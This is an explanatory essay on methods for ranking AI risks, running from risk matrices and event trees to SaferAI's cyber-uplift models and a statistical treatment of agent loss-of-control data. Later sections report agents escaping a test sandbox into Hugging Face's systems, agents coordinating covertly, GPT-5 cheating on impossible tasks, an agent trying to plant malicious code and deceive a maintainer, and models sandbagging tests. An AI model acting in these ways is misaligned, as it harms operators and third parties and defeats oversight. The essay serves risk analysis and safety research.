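Many organisations skip these calculations and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. A label or colour in each cell sets the priority. Each axis typically has three to eight bands, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. The UK Met Office, for example, uses a risk matrix to set the level of weather warnings (Taggart and Wilke, 2025, *Warnings based on risk matrices*).

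In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells his example of two fuel leaks, rated with a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, but an ounce counts as negligible damage and 10 pounds as marginal or critical. The hourly leak therefore gets a medium rating and the weekly leak a high one, even though the hourly leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

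Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when severe events are rarer than mild ones, which is usual because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 each gets a low rating, and their product is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 gets a medium rating, but their product is 0.065. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a smaller product than every hazard rated low.

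The underlying problem is that points with the same product lie on a sloping curve, while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out three conditions that Cox proposed to limit the damage:

- Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A steady rise in both likelihood and severity must not jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
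- Risks of equal size should get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The top corner is red, every cell in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest severity band is green, and the rest are yellow. This colouring has a serious defect for ranking rare catastrophes, because anything in the lowest likelihood band is green, however severe. With three equal bands from 0 to 1, severe damage in the AI agent example would be green, although it has by far the largest expected loss.

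Logarithmic bands, each covering a tenfold range, avoid this result because the lowest band does not extend to zero. Risks in the same cell can still differ a hundredfold, because likelihood and severity can each vary tenfold within it and risk is their product.

### The defence of coarse bands

In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's concern using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. As Cox had assumed, the more severe infections were generally rarer. Calculated risks differed by a factor of 1,000 among the infections rated low, but every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than those rated low. The matrix ranked risks in the wrong order only after they added four artificial data points from a fitted curve. Two of these points were rated medium, although their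 calculated risks were well below that of a virus rated low.

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. Their data only modestly support this. None of the 12 infections fell in the two highest risk categories, so the test could not show how well the matrix ranks the most serious risks. The severity figures were also rough judgements in powers of ten.

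A stronger defence of bands is that a precise number can mislead when little evidence supports it. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend order-of-magnitude bands for the likelihood and severity of AI risks that have little or no history. Because these bands have numerical limits, analysts can multiply them as ranges. This avoids Krisper's objection to multiplying arbitrary scores, such as 3 for "high" and 2 for "moderate", as if they were measurements.

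A single band suits scenario A, whose 90 per cent range covers a factor of 9, better than scenario B, whose range covers a factor of 10,000. For B, the analyst could instead mark every band it might plausibly fall in. This sacrifices the simplicity that makes a matrix attractive, but it prevents B from looking as well understood as A.

### Limits that a ranking cannot override

Even the lowest-ranked failure may be unacceptable, so some industries also set fixed limits. A well-known aviation limit is that a failure condition able to cause a fatal accident should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all aircraft systems, divided among an assumed 100 such failure conditions. If an aircraft had 300 of them, each could meet its limit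 while the total accident rate was three times the objective.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also defines the standard in words in *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), where an "extremely improbable" failure condition is one that is not expected to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of a type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 50,000 hours, a failure condition exactly at the one-in-a-billion limit would occur 0.05 times on average across the fleet.

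Testing alone cannot show that a system meets such a limit. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion failure-free hours to put the 95 per cent upper bound at one in a billion per hour. Manufacturers therefore rely on calculation, which may be wrong, and that is a good reason to add requirements that do not depend on a probability. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* refers to a "no-single-failure requirement". It also accepts specific design features for some cabin safety equipment, because nobody can determine the probabilities of the many ways an evacuation might unfold. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added a rule that manufacturers must limit the likelihood of catastrophic combinations of two failures if either could go undetected for more than one flight. An AI agent's monitor that has failed unnoticed is a similar hazard.

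An organisation that sets a numerical limit must also say which estimate has to meet it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 5,000 a year. The medians for scenarios A and B are both within the limit, but only A's mean is, and both 95th percentiles exceed it. For a severe and irreversible loss, a high percentile is the safest choice. It also gives the organisation a reason to investigate B, since better evidence could bring B's 95th percentile within the limit without any change to the system.

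Touzet and colleagues compare how five industries combine probability estimates with fixed requirements:

| Industry | Use of probabilities | Fixed requirement or test |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Event trees and fault trees estimate core damage, radioactive release and harm to the public | The plant must withstand a set list of accidents under pessimistic assumptions |
| Aviation | Analysts rate the likelihood and severity of hazards | An aircraft must still climb after an engine fails at the worst point of take-off |
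| Cybersecurity | Simulations estimate losses in money | Analysts score the severity of known weaknesses, largely apart from their likelihood |
| Finance | Banks estimate value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk | Regulators test banks against severe market downturns or recessions |
| US Navy submarines | Engineers use them selectively, for instance for fires in new battery systems | Verifiable evidence must show that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding |

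They conclude that every industry uses both approaches and that AI developers should do the same. The cybersecurity example is weak, because a severity score does not require a system to withstand anything. The comparison is more convincing for nuclear power, aviation and submarines, where a design that fails the fixed test is unacceptable even if the failure is unlikely.

Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. None of the five industries achieves this. An aircraft that passes the climb test can survive one particular failure but may still crash for another reason, and the one-in-a-billion limit allows a small risk. Touzet and colleagues also acknowledge that developers cannot currently verify the safety of AI systems to that standard. A company can still set narrower requirements for its agent. For example, it could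 require that no single password give access to payments, and test this without estimating how often the agent would look for such a password.

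## Event trees and related models built for AI failures

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would take power from humanity against their designers' intentions and permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He divided the path to this outcome into six steps and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
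|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look worth deploying | 0.40 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
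| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The product is about 5 per cent. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10 per cent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15 per cent of its value doubles the product, so small changes could account for the increase.

All six numbers were Carlsmith's own judgements. He published reviews by philosophers and AI researchers, several of whom gave their own probabilities. Their totals ranged from 0.00002 per cent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77 per cent, from the AI alignment researcher Nate Soares. If each of the six steps had the same probability, that probability would be about 0.96 for Soares and 0.08 for Thorstad. A twelvefold difference at each step therefore produces a nearly four-millionfold difference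 in the total. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, later answered the same questions, and their total was lower than Carlsmith's.

This chain of estimates has no observed frequencies behind its later steps, and it is subject to the bias that affects any long chain of estimates. People can use it to find the step they disagree about, but they cannot use it to rank the catastrophe it describes against other AI failures, because it has only one severe end state.

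### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has built models of several failures in a common unit, money. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, which they developed on cyberattacks by people who use AI. They calculate the risk of each type of attack as follows:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

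In an event tree, the first two factors give the frequency of the initiating event, an attempted attack. The stages of the attack are the branches, and the attack stops if any stage fails.

The analysts first estimate each factor without AI, then again with it. The difference is called uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI affects a type of ransomware attack like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Share of the increase |
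|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 19% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 23% |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.08 | 48% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 10% |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $132 million | |

The last column shows the logarithm of each factor's growth divided by the logarithm of the total growth, which is how the SaferAI team attributes uplift. Here, defenders would gain most from learning which stage of the attack has become easier.

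In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible scenarios, then narrowed them to nine. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to state agencies stealing secrets. The researchers favoured attacks that were already common and acknowledge that this could exclude new ones, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles on its own.

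The team based the stages on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The team did not use a more detailed attack tree for one particular network because data at that level are sparse and networks differ too much for one to represent them all.

The estimates without AI come from crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from the two or three years before the study. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The team gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, including three it had falsified along with their justifications, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he read them critically, but the test covered only one reviewer and cannot show that the other nine probabilities were right.

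### From a benchmark score to a branch probability

Nobody has enough data on AI-assisted attacks to estimate the uplift directly, so the team used benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. It asked experts what value a factor would take if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve every task up to a given one in the ranking. The answers link a benchmark score to a branch probability, so analysts can enter a new AI model's score without questioning the experts again.

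That link is weakest when the benchmark tasks least resemble the attack. For example, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is needed for phishing, one of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues assume that skill at the benchmark tasks gives some indication of the other skills an attack requires.

The team used the IDEA protocol and approached 43 experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges, for a single ransomware scenario. To save work, the team did not ask about any stage that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. Leaving out one such stage is reasonable, because its probability could rise by a factor of at most 1.18. But if AI raised the probability of five stages from 0.85 to 1, the chance of a successful attack would more than double.

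The team also simplified the dependence between stages by asking only for the probability of each stage given success at the previous one. It argued that this is enough because an attack needs every stage to succeed. That holds only if success at one stage guarantees success at all the earlier ones, and the team says its list need not follow the order of the attack. Suppose half of all targets are weakly defended, and each of ten stages succeeds with probability 0.9 against them and 0.1 against the rest. The true chance of completing all ten is 0.17. Conditioning each stage only on the one before gives 0.08, because it leaves out most of the evidence that the target is weak.

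The team combined the answers by fitting a probability curve to each estimate and running a Monte Carlo simulation. In each draw, the simulation picked one expert at random and took every factor from that expert's curves. This is a good choice because an expert who expects AI to help with one stage probably expects it to help with others, and mixing experts within a draw would hide that correlation.

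### What the cyber models produced

Murray and colleagues compared the estimates without AI with estimates for two levels of AI capability. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best systems solved 55 per cent of Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench tasks. The second was an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

At the first level, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. At the second level, expected damage was significantly higher again. In the models, AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver. Successful ransomware attacks rose steeply against small companies but only modestly against large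 ones, so there was no clear sign that AI was helping criminals move on to bigger targets.

The increases are ratios, so ranking risks by them can mislead. If AI triples a type of fraud that costs $10 million a year, it adds $20 million, but if it raises a $1 billion expected damage from sabotaged power plants by a fifth, it adds $200 million.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell when attackers used current AI. One explanation is that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But the team also found a flaw in the estimates, which came from a language model. The human-reviewed figures without AI often had a long upper tail, and the language model gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a curve whose mean depends on its lowest value,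 its peak and its highest value:

mean = (lowest + 4 × peak + highest) / 6

Suppose the curve without AI runs from 10 to 1,000 attackers, with a peak at 20 and a mean of 182, and the curve with AI runs from 15 to 40, with a peak at 25 and a mean of 26. With AI, the most likely number of attackers rises by a quarter, but the mean falls by 86 per cent. A fall in the mean in these two scenarios is therefore no evidence that AI makes the attacks less dangerous.

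Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published them because some can be tested and because other experts can then say which ones they dispute. For example, one ransomware model predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per criminal group will rise enough for security companies to notice.

### Language models as estimators

The nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The team described five imaginary cybersecurity experts to the model and asked for an estimate from each one's point of view. One human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

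On the scenario that both groups assessed, the language model's branch probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 per cent lower, the expected damage would be 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the human estimate of the total increase was in places more than ten times the language model's.

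Human experts and the language model also responded differently to better AI. The experts gave a higher total risk as the hardest task the AI could solve became harder, and the upper tail of their estimates grew. The language model sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes little sense when that AI can also do everything the weaker one can. The uncertainty in its estimates showed no clear trend.

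The human experts were also an imperfect standard. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate for every level of capability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

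In earlier tests, the language model's estimates from the two benchmarks agreed to within 3.6 percentage points, and its reasoning resembled that of one of two groups of human experts. These results show consistency but don't establish accuracy. Five imaginary experts who share one language model will also share its mistakes, so agreement among them adds little evidence of accuracy. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A capable model might even bias its answers deliberately.

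The gap between the language model's and the human experts' estimates of quantities matters most for a ranking. If the model's estimates are equally far below the experts' in every scenario, the ranking stays the same. But human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, so nobody knows whether the gap is the same in the other eight.

### Searching for hazards before estimating them

A model of nine known attacks would not help the company in the AI agent example if nobody had listed the agent's most dangerous action. Wisakanto and colleagues put more effort into finding scenarios. In their framework, probabilistic risk assessment for AI, the assessor works through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to reach, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor considers harm from both the system's competence and its incompetence,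 then traces paths forward from the system's features and backward from possible harms.

For the AI agent, this search would include its ability to send messages to staff. An assessor who asked what harm that could do might think of the agent persuading an employee to make a payment, a path the original event tree left out. The drawback is a long list of scenarios, which Murray and colleagues call systematic but potentially overwhelming.

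Wisakanto and colleagues then assign each scenario one of ten risk levels by combining its order-of-magnitude bands for likelihood and severity. To estimate likelihood, the assessor can multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. The assessor judges these probabilities using whatever tests and incidents are available, and must record the assumptions in writing. For an agent that oversteps its permissions without human misuse, the assessor would have to replace the second probability with the chance that the agent attempts an out-of-scope action.

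The uncertainty grows when analysts multiply bands. If each of the three probabilities could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, their product could span a thousandfold range. Even if the three are independent and every part of each band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90 per cent of results spans a factor of about 46. Putting the scenario in a single tenfold band would hide most of that spread.

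Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why AI systems have no close equivalent to the part failure rates used in reactor studies. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure records, as they can with a reactor's pumps and valves, and the network's behaviour may change whenever a developer retrains it. The researchers compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

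### Networks for thresholds, and methods without numbers

AI developers have promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain levels of danger, but most of their definitions of those levels rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found few numbers in them. Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity as a threshold but later dropped it.

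They recommend Bayesian networks for setting numerical thresholds and illustrate the approach with phishing, without proposing a definitive threshold. A small invented network shows the advantage of allowing for errors in a test. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that an AI model can write phishing emails as well as an expert. A phishing campaign succeeds with probability 0.2 if it can and 0.05 if it cannot, which gives 0.095 overall. The developer will add safeguards if this figure reaches 0.15. The AI then passes a test that 90 per cent of expert-level models and 20 per cent of weaker ones would pass. The chance that it writes at expert level rises to 0.66, and the chance of a successful campaign rises to 0.149, just below the threshold. A developer who treated the pass as proof of expert-level ability would use 0.2 and add the safeguards.

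Where data for a Bayesian network are missing, analysts use expert estimates and, as in BET_EF, count each one as a set number of observations. They can also include defences, such as better spam filters. This makes the network useful for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, while SaferAI's scenarios describe in more detail how an attack would unfold. But a standard Bayesian network has no loops, so it cannot directly show attackers adapting to a filter and defenders adapting in turn.

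Both approaches suit misuse better than loss of control. A criminal can send phishing emails with or without AI, so phishing without AI provides a clear baseline for measuring uplift. Loss of control has no such baseline, because without an AI agent the company would have no out-of-scope agent actions.

Studies of loss of control have therefore turned to STPA, Leveson's method of searching for unsafe commands and missing feedback. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied it to other researchers' argument that a closely monitored AI agent would not leak data. He listed potentially unsafe commands, explored how some of them might arise, and concluded that the method can reveal causes that a less structured search would miss. Carlucci and colleagues' study of coding agents followed in 2026. An analyst could use such findings to add branches to an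 event tree. If STPA shows that an order to pause the agent might arrive too late, the company can measure how long a pause takes and how quickly the agent can make a payment.

### Trees for whole families of catastrophe

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum tried to cover a whole class of disasters in one fault tree. It shows how an AI that repeatedly improves itself could cause a catastrophe and marks the points where people might prevent it. Barrett and Baum took the structure from published work on the subject and left the probabilities for later.

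A bowtie diagram also covers many paths. It places one event in the middle, such as losing control of an AI system, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. This saves space because every cause leads to the same consequences. However, it can put safeguards in the wrong order if the consequences depend on the cause.

In the AI agent example, suppose half of all missed breaches involve a stray password and half involve permissions that are too wide. Severe damage follows 1.9 per cent of the first kind and 0.1 per cent of the second, an average of 1 per cent. Removing stray passwords would therefore prevent 95 per cent of severe damage, but a bowtie that used the average for both kinds would give a figure of 50 per cent.

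A family-wide tree has the same problem on a larger scale. One branch may cover thousands of situations, and an expert estimating its probability has to average over all of them. Two experts who imagine different situations may give different probabilities even if they agree about every particular case. Smaller scenarios avoid this but cover less of the family.

### Asking experts to rank risks directly

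Experts can rate risks much more quickly without an event tree. In a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, reported in July 2026, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. SaferAI needed 50 estimates per expert to model one scenario. At that rate, modelling one scenario for each of the 24 risks would take 1,200 estimates per expert, and each risk would probably need several scenarios.

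A survey can therefore cover far more risks and draw on far more people. It can include risks such as gradual job loss, which have no clear initiating event and which the SaferAI team does not claim it can model. A survey may well be the better tool for deciding which risks to examine first.

An event tree shows why each failure ranks where it does. Suppose two experts rate AI-assisted sabotage of power plants very differently. A survey records the disagreement but may not explain it. With a tree, they might discover that they agree about how many groups would try and how much damage a success would do, but disagree about whether AI helps an attacker get from office computers to the machinery. Researchers could test that, and analysts could then change one branch and recalculate. A survey team would have to ask every expert again, and some might not have read the result.

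A tree also makes it easier to see when two entries in a list overlap. An AI agent that steals passwords might count as both a security failure and a loss of control, so experts in a survey could rate both highly because of the same scenario. A tree would show the steps the two risks share and any safeguard that reduced both.

None of this by itself makes the tree's ranking more accurate. If its branch probabilities are guesses by nine people, the direct judgement of 272 people may be just as good. The tree has an advantage only when there is better evidence about some of the steps than about the whole sequence.

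### The workshop's objections

Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 workshop paper is a useful source of criticism because several of its authors built these models. Workshop participants doubted that any set of scenarios covers enough of what AI could do, and they suggested treating many current estimates as lower bounds.

Lower bounds are a poor basis for ranking failures if some are much further below the true frequencies than others. Suppose a model puts one failure at 0.004 a year and another at 0.002. If its scenarios include 80 per cent of the real risk for the first and 20 per cent for the second, the true frequencies are 0.005 and 0.01, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. The SaferAI models include no allowance for missing paths. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such an allowance is important but say they omitted it for simplicity.

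Another difficulty is that most current models treat factors as independent when they may be correlated. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with five factors has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. Murray and colleagues point to a more general common cause. If an AI performs below its real ability in tests, because the testers did not try hard enough or because it held back deliberately, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

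Rapid change makes the models harder to build and keep up to date. Attackers and defenders adapt, sometimes within a single attack, but a model describes one moment. Data on attacks without AI will become harder to find as AI spreads. A panel of experts may also need a month of part-time work for one scenario, by which time a developer may have released a better AI. The modellers therefore link benchmark scores to branch probabilities, which lets them update an estimate as soon as a new score appears. Once AI systems can solve the whole benchmark, however, further improvement no longer changes the score or the estimate. Workshop participants generally preferred to revise a model when something important happened, such as a new kind of attack, rather than only on fixed dates. They also wanted a record of the assumptions behind each number, so that analysts would know which assumptions the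 event had shown to be wrong.

The lack of validation is a harder objection to answer, because the catastrophes in these models have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can check a flood model against past floods. Jackson and colleagues reply that decision-makers need only enough information to choose sensibly, and that several rough models may provide it if they agree on the order of the options, even when their estimates of damage differ widely. Agreement is a fair standard for a ranking, but it is easy to overrate. Two models that order three safeguards at random have a one in six chance of agreeing. Models that use the same benchmarks and the same language model to make estimates may also agree because they share an error.

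Jackson and colleagues also propose testing parts of a model. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well novices with and without access to an AI complete a task, such as breaking into a test network. If the analysts record their prediction beforehand, the result can show that a branch probability is wrong. Such a study can test whether AI helps an attacker complete one stage, but not how many people would try the attack or how much damage a successful one would do. The human experts and the language model disagreed most on quantities like these.

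## What AI incidents and tests can say about the branches

Uplift studies measure what people can do with AI's help. Evidence about agents that overstep their permissions on their own comes from incident reports and tests, and developers and researchers published many of both in 2026. The largest case was in July, when agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

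The company in the AI agent example could consult this material for every number in its event tree, from how often the initiating event occurs to how likely a missed breach is to cause severe damage.

### An audit of the published record

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 incidents and 102 agent evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. It is a single-author preprint, and Bouke also built the model that determined the audit's questions.

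An incident qualified if an AI agent had caused or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator had approved, and a developer, evaluator or public body had published its own account of it. An evaluation qualified if the agent took more than one step and the researchers measured unauthorised actions, shortcuts, stopping, persistence or running out of tries. Bouke stopped searching when two rounds in a row found nothing new.

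Of the 22 incidents, 12 happened in evaluations, nine in training or internal tests, and one in ordinary use. The agent had an effect outside its scope in 20 of them. It continued instead of stopping or asking for help in 13, and five reports contain nothing about stopping.

A company has little reason to publish a report when its boundary works, so the figure of 20 in 22, about 91 per cent, cannot be read as the rate at which boundaries fail. In the example, the boundary blocks 90 of 100 attempts. If the company published all ten breaches and one blocked attempt, 10 of its 11 reports would describe a breach, which is also 91 per cent. Bouke accepts that the incident record cannot give a failure probability for the boundary, because the reports leave out how many attempts came before the successful one.

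Evaluations should be more useful because researchers know how many runs they made. Of the 102 evaluations, 87 recorded either an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's rules, and 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, but only 20 did both. Only 11 clearly separated blocked attempts from effective ones, and 79 did not distinguish an agent that ran out of tries from one that failed. None recorded everything Bouke needed to estimate the whole process.

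The exact counts are uncertain. Two coders working independently gave the same answer about whether the task was feasible for only 55 per cent of incidents, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". A further check of 50 of the 102 evaluations changed 108 of 550 answers, and the other 52 evaluations did not get that check. However, Bouke shows that resolving all the doubtful answers one way or the other does not change the main conclusions.

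### How the chance of a breach grows with each try

The example's tree treats each task as a single occasion for overstepping. Real agents often try many times, and each try is another occasion. In Bouke's model, a try can end the task in three ways: the agent completes it within scope, stops safely, or breaches the boundary. Otherwise the agent goes on to the next try, including when the boundary has blocked an attempt. The chance of a breach on any one try is:

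e = a × b

Here, a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the chance that the environment lets it through. They correspond to the first two branches of the tree, except that they apply to one try instead of a whole task. Let s be the chance of completion on each try and g the chance of a safe stop, so that h = s + g + e is the chance that the task ends on that try. A monitor that halts the agent would add a fourth term to h. If all these chances stay constant, the probability of a breach within K tries is:

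F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The bracketed term is the chance that the task has ended by try K, and e/h is the share of endings that are breaches. If the chances vary between tries, the analyst multiplies the chance of reaching each try by the chance of a breach on it, then adds the results.

Bouke gives an example in which an agent has ten tries and never stops safely. If completion and breach each have a chance of 0.01 per try, the chance that a try ends the task, h, is 0.02, and the probability of a breach within ten tries is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10), or 0.091. For a second agent, with both chances at 0.1, that probability is 0.446. Completion and breach are equally likely for each agent, but the second agent's tasks end sooner, so more of its breaches fall within the ten tries.

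A rate measured at one retry limit therefore can't be used as a branch probability at another. Suppose two agents face a task they cannot complete, so s is zero. On each try, Agent X has a 0.001 chance of a breach and a 0.099 chance of stopping safely, while Agent Y has a 0.00075 chance of a breach and never stops.

| Retry limit | Agent X: chance of a breach | Agent Y: chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
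| 7 tries | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| 50 tries | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 500 tries | 1.0% | 31% |

A test with a limit of seven tries would find the same breach rate for both agents, close to the 0.5 per cent per task that the example's first two branches imply. If the company then allowed 50 tries, the true rate would be about twice the test result for agent X and about seven times the test result for agent Y. A company that tolerates a breach in 1 per cent of such tasks could let agent X keep trying indefinitely, but it would have to limit agent Y to 13 tries.

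The outcome here depends on whether the agent stops safely, which developers can influence. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of one group of tasks, but on 9 per cent when it could flag a task for human review. The option may have made the model less inclined to cheat as well as more inclined to stop, and the published totals don't show how much each effect contributed.

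An agent may also be unable to stop. In one incident, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. A company that recorded only the outcome would blame the agent's persistence instead of the configuration error.

The formula assumes that the chances stay constant from one try to the next. This is a strong assumption, because an agent may become bolder as ordinary methods fail, or change its behaviour when it knows that few tries remain. In 90 of the 102 evaluations, the researchers did not state whether the agent knew its limit on tries. They also used 17 different units for a try, from one use of a tool to a minute of running time, so even correctly estimated rates may not be comparable.

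Running several agents creates more chances of a breach. If each of 100 independent agents has a 0.52 per cent chance of a breach, the probability of at least one is 41 per cent. In seven of the incidents, however, agents shared information through channels nobody had provided for that purpose. If the agents are not independent, the probability of at least one breach could be anywhere from 0.52 to 52 per cent, and sharing information might also raise each agent's chance.

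### Tasks the agent cannot complete

Published incidents don't show how often the tree's initiating event occurs. Six of the 22 incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its scope, and nine reports are unclear on this point, but nobody has published how many similar tasks passed without incident. The company can count such tasks in its own logs.

The Hugging Face case allows a comparison between tasks. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent). These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

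Bouke turns these percentages into a ratio. If agents discussed D tasks in all, they discussed 0.93D of the 198 never-solved tasks and 0.07D of the other 700:

ratio = (0.93D / 198) / (0.07D / 700) = 47

D cancels out of the calculation. One line of Bouke's paper has 0.97 where it should have 0.07, but the result is right. Because 93 per cent is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

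The calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. It also counts each task once, regardless of how many agents worked on it or for how long. If agents tried each never-solved task ten times as often as each of the others, the ratio per try might be nearer 5 than 47. Some of the 198 tasks may also have been very hard rather than impossible. The ratio is good evidence that unauthorised coordination was much more common on unsolved tasks, but it does not give the probability of a breach for either group.

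Ordinary tasks can matter even when the ratio is high. Suppose the ratio applied to out-of-scope attempts by the company's agent. The agent makes an attempt on 5 per cent of the tasks it cannot complete, so it would make one on about 0.1 per cent of those it can. In a year with 20,000 ordinary tasks and 200 impossible ones, it would make about 21 attempts on the ordinary tasks and 10 on the impossible ones. The company's tree starts with an impossible task, so it would leave out two-thirds of the attempts.

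### A count from 122 test runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, using seven models. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive the person responsible for it, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

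AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models, and subtraction gives the rest. The last column shows the exact 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated as if the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
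| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0–14.6% |

The overall rate of 8.2 per cent depends on how many runs each model had. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to take such actions, a difference at least this large in this direction would arise only about 1 time in 60. A company using one of these models should start from that model's row, even though its interval is wider.

The true uncertainty is even greater because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 61 independent runs, the overall interval would widen to 2.7–18 per cent.

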